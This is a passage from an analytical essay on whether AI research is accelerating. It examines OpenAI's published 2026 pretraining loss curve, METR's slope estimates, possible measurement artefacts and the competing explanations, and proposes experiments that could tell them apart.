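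This explanation would account for METR's findings that early progress was unusually slow and that other causes played a large role in late 2025. It would also help explain why the acceleration shrinks to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, since OpenAI's faster pace already falls within the baseline period. And it weakens the argument from persistence, because OpenAI's line stayed steeper after 2024 without much help from AI researchers.

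METR's finding about training compute does not clearly rule it out either, because RL compute that starts small can grow a lot without adding much to the total. The company could also have found a better RL recipe that needed no extra compute.

The timing is harder for nostalgebraist to explain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in early 2025, months before the break, so the delay must have been in making RL work at scale, not in adopting it. The public data for single companies are also sparse and noisy, as nostalgebraist concedes, and two breaks of similar size could have different causes.

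### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful single data series would be Anthropic's monthly R&D compute since 2024, excluding final training runs and serving customers. If that compute stayed close to its earlier trend after October 2025, Tadepalli's objection would fail. If it rose well above the trend, METR's 80% figure could be right only as a claim about what prompted the spending.

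Measuring progress in pretraining and RL separately would test nostalgebraist's explanation. If the late arrival of RL caused the acceleration, the gain from applying RL to a given pretrained model should jump while pretraining efficiency stays on its old trend, and overall progress should bend once and then follow a straight line. If AI labour is speeding up research, pretraining, RL, data handling and inference efficiency should all improve faster, and the line should keep getting steeper as the models doing the research improve. OpenAI's pretraining loss, which RL cannot affect, has fallen faster since early 2026, so RL alone can't explain OpenAI's acceleration.

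Measuring the exponents would take an experiment inside a company. The company could give comparable teams either the usual compute or twice as much, and either the newest internal model or an old one, then measure the compute multipliers of the recipes they found. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, doubling the compute should make a team about 37% faster whichever model it uses. If experiments are a strict bottleneck, the newest model would add little for teams that had already used up their compute, and much more for teams with some to spare.

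Anthropic already has the first two kinds of data, and METR saw at least some of that data. McCandlish has promised a report with the company's own analysis of its pace.

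## How can one tell which input is the limit, as in OpenAI's 2026 loss curve?

To find out which input limits a method, researchers change one input, keep the others fixed and see whether performance improves. Outsiders can rarely do this for the largest models. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved for almost three years and then began to fall quickly in early 2026, but the company has not published how much compute, data and new research went into each model.

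### Four tests

| Suspected limit | Keep fixed | Change | Result if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Recipe, including the source of data | Train with more compute | Performance rises as much as the scaling law predicts |
| Data | Algorithm and compute | Replace repeated or poor text with fresh, useful text | Gains that had faded resume |
| Algorithm | Compute and data | Use a new architecture or training method | Performance rises |
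| Test | The models | Use a harder or different test | Differences appear that the old test missed |

Checking whether compute is the limit requires a scaling law fitted in advance, because almost any extra compute brings some improvement and one has to know how much to expect. Changing the test is usually the check that takes the least compute, because it requires no training. For example, harder tasks would have narrowed METR's very wide estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon.

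Several inputs can limit a model at once. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the best use of 10^24 FLOP is to train a model with 96 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens. Making that model ten times larger would remove 28% of the reducible loss, and so would training the original model on ten times as much text. Doing both would remove 56%. Someone who tested only one of these changes might wrongly conclude that the input they increased was the only limit.

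The limiting input can also change with the compute budget. An algorithm that helps only in large runs will show no gain in a small test, and a shortage of data may not matter until the model has grown.

### OpenAI's loss series

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models (models after pretraining but before RL) going back to GPT-3.5. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the company measured them on a fixed snapshot of its own code kept out of training. The table combines OpenAI's values, figures from Kaplan's reply as reported by IT之家, and Mowshowitz's comparisons.

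| Model | Release | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Close to GPT-4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | Close to GPT-4.5 |
| Latest models | 2026 | Below 0.80 |

Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham, writing for METR on 24 November, fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's loss curve. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased internal model that OpenAI had plotted. METR has since put the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

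The ratio is uncertain partly because the earlier slope is so small. With the later slope held at 0.156, the ratio is four if the earlier slope is 0.039 and about ten if it is 0.016. Another reason is that the fit estimates a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break from at most 13 models, only some of which came out after the break.

The line's rate of 0.022 averages one early drop with a long flat stretch, which GPT-4.5 briefly interrupted. The loss fell from 0.99 to 0.91 by March 2023, and almost three years later GPT-5.2 was still near 0.91.

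Part of that flat stretch probably comes from OpenAI reusing base models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, which suggests that OpenAI built them on the same pretrained model or on close relatives. A new product built on an old base model can't show any progress in pretraining, however much RL improves it. A row of such products on a chart of loss against release date may therefore mean that OpenAI was hardly trying to lower the loss, rather than that it tried and failed.

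### The pretraining "wall"

Many people read the period as a failure. In late 2024, headlines announced that scaling was dead, because companies reportedly no longer saw enough return from larger pretraining runs. In January 2025, Caputo wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that there was growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall". He was concerned about the legal consequences, because the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China were preparing rules that largely assumed larger pretraining runs would drive progress.

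GPT-4.5 came out the next month to a weak reception, and GPT-5 then used less pretraining compute. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and saw this as a disaster.

People used "wall" for two problems. In one, the loss falls by less than the scaling law predicts. In the other, it falls as predicted, but the finished model is not useful enough to justify the cost. The comparison with Claude is evidence of the second problem because it shows that a better recipe could produce a better coding model with less pretraining. OpenAI's recipe was therefore a limit on coding. The comparison does not show that more compute had stopped lowering the loss, and GPT-4.5's loss was lower than GPT-4o's.

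To tell whether that loss fell short of the prediction, one would need a scaling curve for GPT-4.5's recipe and the amount of compute used in the run. OpenAI has published neither. Those who said pretraining had hit a wall may therefore have been right about the commercial return at the time, but their claim was premature for pretraining in general.

GPT-4.5 also makes the 2026 acceleration look a little less dramatic. OpenAI had already reached a loss of 0.876 with that model in February 2025, then went back to base models with losses near 0.91. GPT-5.5 returned OpenAI to about the level of GPT-4.5. The fall from 0.91 to about 0.76, the lowest loss at which OpenAI has described a model's results, is 0.15, and OpenAI had achieved nearly a quarter of it a year earlier.

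### Is the acceleration real?

Mowshowitz notes that the tokenizer may have changed without a correction for it, and that the set of held-out code is small. Both weaknesses in the data could support Toby Ord's suspicion of a measurement artefact.

OpenAI replaced its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and a tokenizer that splits text into fewer tokens raises the loss per token. If the new one used 3% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code and the company made no correction, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.877 on GPT-4's scale. Progress before 2026 would then have been faster than the chart shows, and the ratio between the slopes would shrink from seven to perhaps four or five. The tokenizer changed in 2024, however, so it can't explain the fall that began in 2026.

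The small dataset causes less random error in comparisons between models because they all predict the same code. An unusually hard file raises all the losses together, so it has less effect on the differences between them. The greater danger is that the code is unrepresentative, since newer models might have improved more on the few kinds of programming in the snapshot than on others.

The age of the code could matter too. If OpenAI took the snapshot recently, the code may include libraries and coding habits that did not exist when the company trained GPT-4. A newer model would then predict the code better because its training data were more recent. Models that share an old base would gain nothing from this, and the first new base model would gain all at once, much as the chart shows. OpenAI could check by measuring the same models on other text, including code written after it finished collecting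 training data for all of them.

Anthropic's loss curve is the best evidence that the acceleration in OpenAI's curve is not purely an artefact. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Anthropic measures loss on different data, so a quirk of OpenAI's codebase could not have affected it. METR adds that part of the contrast between the two companies may come from earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. The acceleration is therefore probably real, but the sevenfold figure probably also partly reflects how little OpenAI's loss had moved before.

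Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at the same time as OpenAI's loss. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR offer a possible explanation in a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they use many output tokens as well as in how well they predict the next one. Both indexes allow long outputs, so better use of tokens could have raised the scores while the loss was flat.

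This fits the earlier history, since Epoch AI found that most capability measures accelerated when reasoning models arrived, during the flat stretch in OpenAI's loss. But for the index to stay on its trend line in 2026, gains from better use of tokens would have had to slow at about the time pretraining sped up. That would be a coincidence unless OpenAI moved chips or researchers from that work to pretraining.

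The indexes may also be slow to show a break in the trend. The forum writer dprkay suggests they might tend to produce straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models. Either way, loss falling seven times as fast does not mean that capability is rising seven times as fast.

### What could have caused it

In an essay footnote reported by the Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. OpenAI knows what went into its models, so its account deserves more weight than outside guesses. It also had some reason to emphasise automation, because the same essay warns that AI-driven research could bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. But the footnote gives no figures and groups research with compute, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

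Larger training runs would explain the timing of the break that METR found well. In 2025, You told Transformer that training a model with a hundred times more compute every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he thought unrealistic. A new model every three years would require fivefold annual growth, which might be feasible. GPT-4 was released in March 2023, and the break came within weeks of three years later. Epoch AI's researchers also expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

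No published figure confirms that it did, and OpenAI did not carry out all the scaling it had planned. In August 2026 the company announced that it had temporarily slowed down for safety reasons. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that OpenAI had paused RL training on models intended for release for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. So the improvement up to that point did not depend on the largest run, though it could still have come from runs much larger than those of 2024.

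A backlog of research would produce a similar curve. Better pretraining methods don't lower the published loss until a company trains a new base model with them. If research triples the efficiency of pretraining each year and a company keeps its old base model for two years, pretraining for the next one will be nine times as efficient, even though the pace of research never changed. OpenAI could also have spread the backlog over several models, which would look like a steeper slope instead of a single jump.

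Whether the cause is larger runs after a pause or a backlog, the recent slope overstates the lasting rate of progress. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to a model with a loss of 0.76 by November 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year. That is twice the slope METR found for the earlier period but about a quarter of the recent one. If OpenAI has mostly been catching up, the decline should slow towards that average once the company has used up the backlog and the chips it had been waiting for.

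If AI systems are now doing much of the research, the fall in loss should continue or become steeper. METR guesses that AI help accounts for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, but that guess is about a different company and about performance on tasks, not loss. OpenAI's measurements suggest that AI help came too late to have started the fall. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the estimated success rate of its agents on research tasks of two to four hours was 23% in March 2026, the month after the break, and 46% in October. The first base models with lower losses must have been in development before March, when agents could do even less.

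OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. In Greenblatt's formula, with exponents of 0.45 for compute and 0.55 for labour, losing that much compute would slow software progress by about 15%, and losing that many people would slow it by about 24%. To offset either loss, the agents would have to make research roughly 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. The exponents and survey answers are rough, but they suggest that AI help is unlikely to be the main cause of a fourfold to tenfold change in slope. The agents may matter more for the next models, since the company says that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest ones.

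Better data could have lowered the loss without more compute or a new algorithm. Raschka expects some of the gains from pretraining to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. That choice affects OpenAI's chart because a model trained on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's, will predict OpenAI's code better. If this was the main cause, the loss on ordinary prose should have fallen much less. OpenAI has not published that comparison, so there is little evidence for this explanation, but nothing rules it out.

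The evidence best fits the explanation that OpenAI returned to pretraining after a pause, with more chips and several years of research to apply. This explains the near-identical losses during the flat stretch, the timing, and the weaker bend at Anthropic, whose loss had kept falling. AI help and better data probably contributed too. To separate the effect of chips from that of research, one would have to know how much extra compute would have produced the same fall in loss.

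### Why the fall cannot be converted into compute

Suppose OpenAI's loss fell from 0.90 to 0.76. If the loss follows a power law with a floor E and an exponent κ, the old recipe would have needed this many times as much compute to achieve the same fall:

((0.90 − E) / (0.76 − E))^(1/κ)

OpenAI doesn't know the floor for its code and has not published an exponent. The table shows the result for a few illustrative assumptions.

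| Assumed floor | Exponent 0.05 | Exponent 0.10 | Exponent 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| 0.50 | 5,500 times | 74 times | 18 times |
| 0.65 | 14 million times | 3,700 times | 240 times |

All of these exponents are within the range that researchers have reported for other data. The floors are guesses, but OpenAI expects its models to reach losses of 0.68 to 0.70, so even 0.65 is not absurd. (The starting point matters as well. From GPT-4's loss of 0.91, the figure of 29 becomes 37.)

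The higher the loss floor, the larger the share of reducible loss that the same fall removes. With no floor, going from 0.90 to 0.76 removes 16% of the loss. With a floor of 0.50 it removes 35% of the reducible part, and with a floor of 0.65 it removes 56%. A lower exponent means each of those reductions takes more compute.

Outsiders who knew the right cell of the table would still know only the increase in effective compute. If that increase were 18-fold, the loss would be the same whether OpenAI used 18 times as much compute with the old recipe, used six times as much with a recipe that was three times as efficient, or used no more compute and relied entirely on better algorithms and data.

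OpenAI could separate these possibilities with fairly small experiments. It would train models with its 2024 and 2026 algorithms on both its 2024 and 2026 data, at several compute budgets, and test every model on the same code. A 10^22 FLOP run would use a ten-thousandth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run. Comparing the four combinations would show how much the new algorithms and the new data each added, and comparing budgets within each combination would show the return to compute. Some larger runs would still be necessary, because the benefits of certain improvements only appear at scale.

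Knowing just the training compute of the 13 published models would help a great deal. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve of loss against compute as the earlier ones, larger runs would be enough to explain the fall in loss. If they lay well below it, better algorithms or data must have caused part of the fall.
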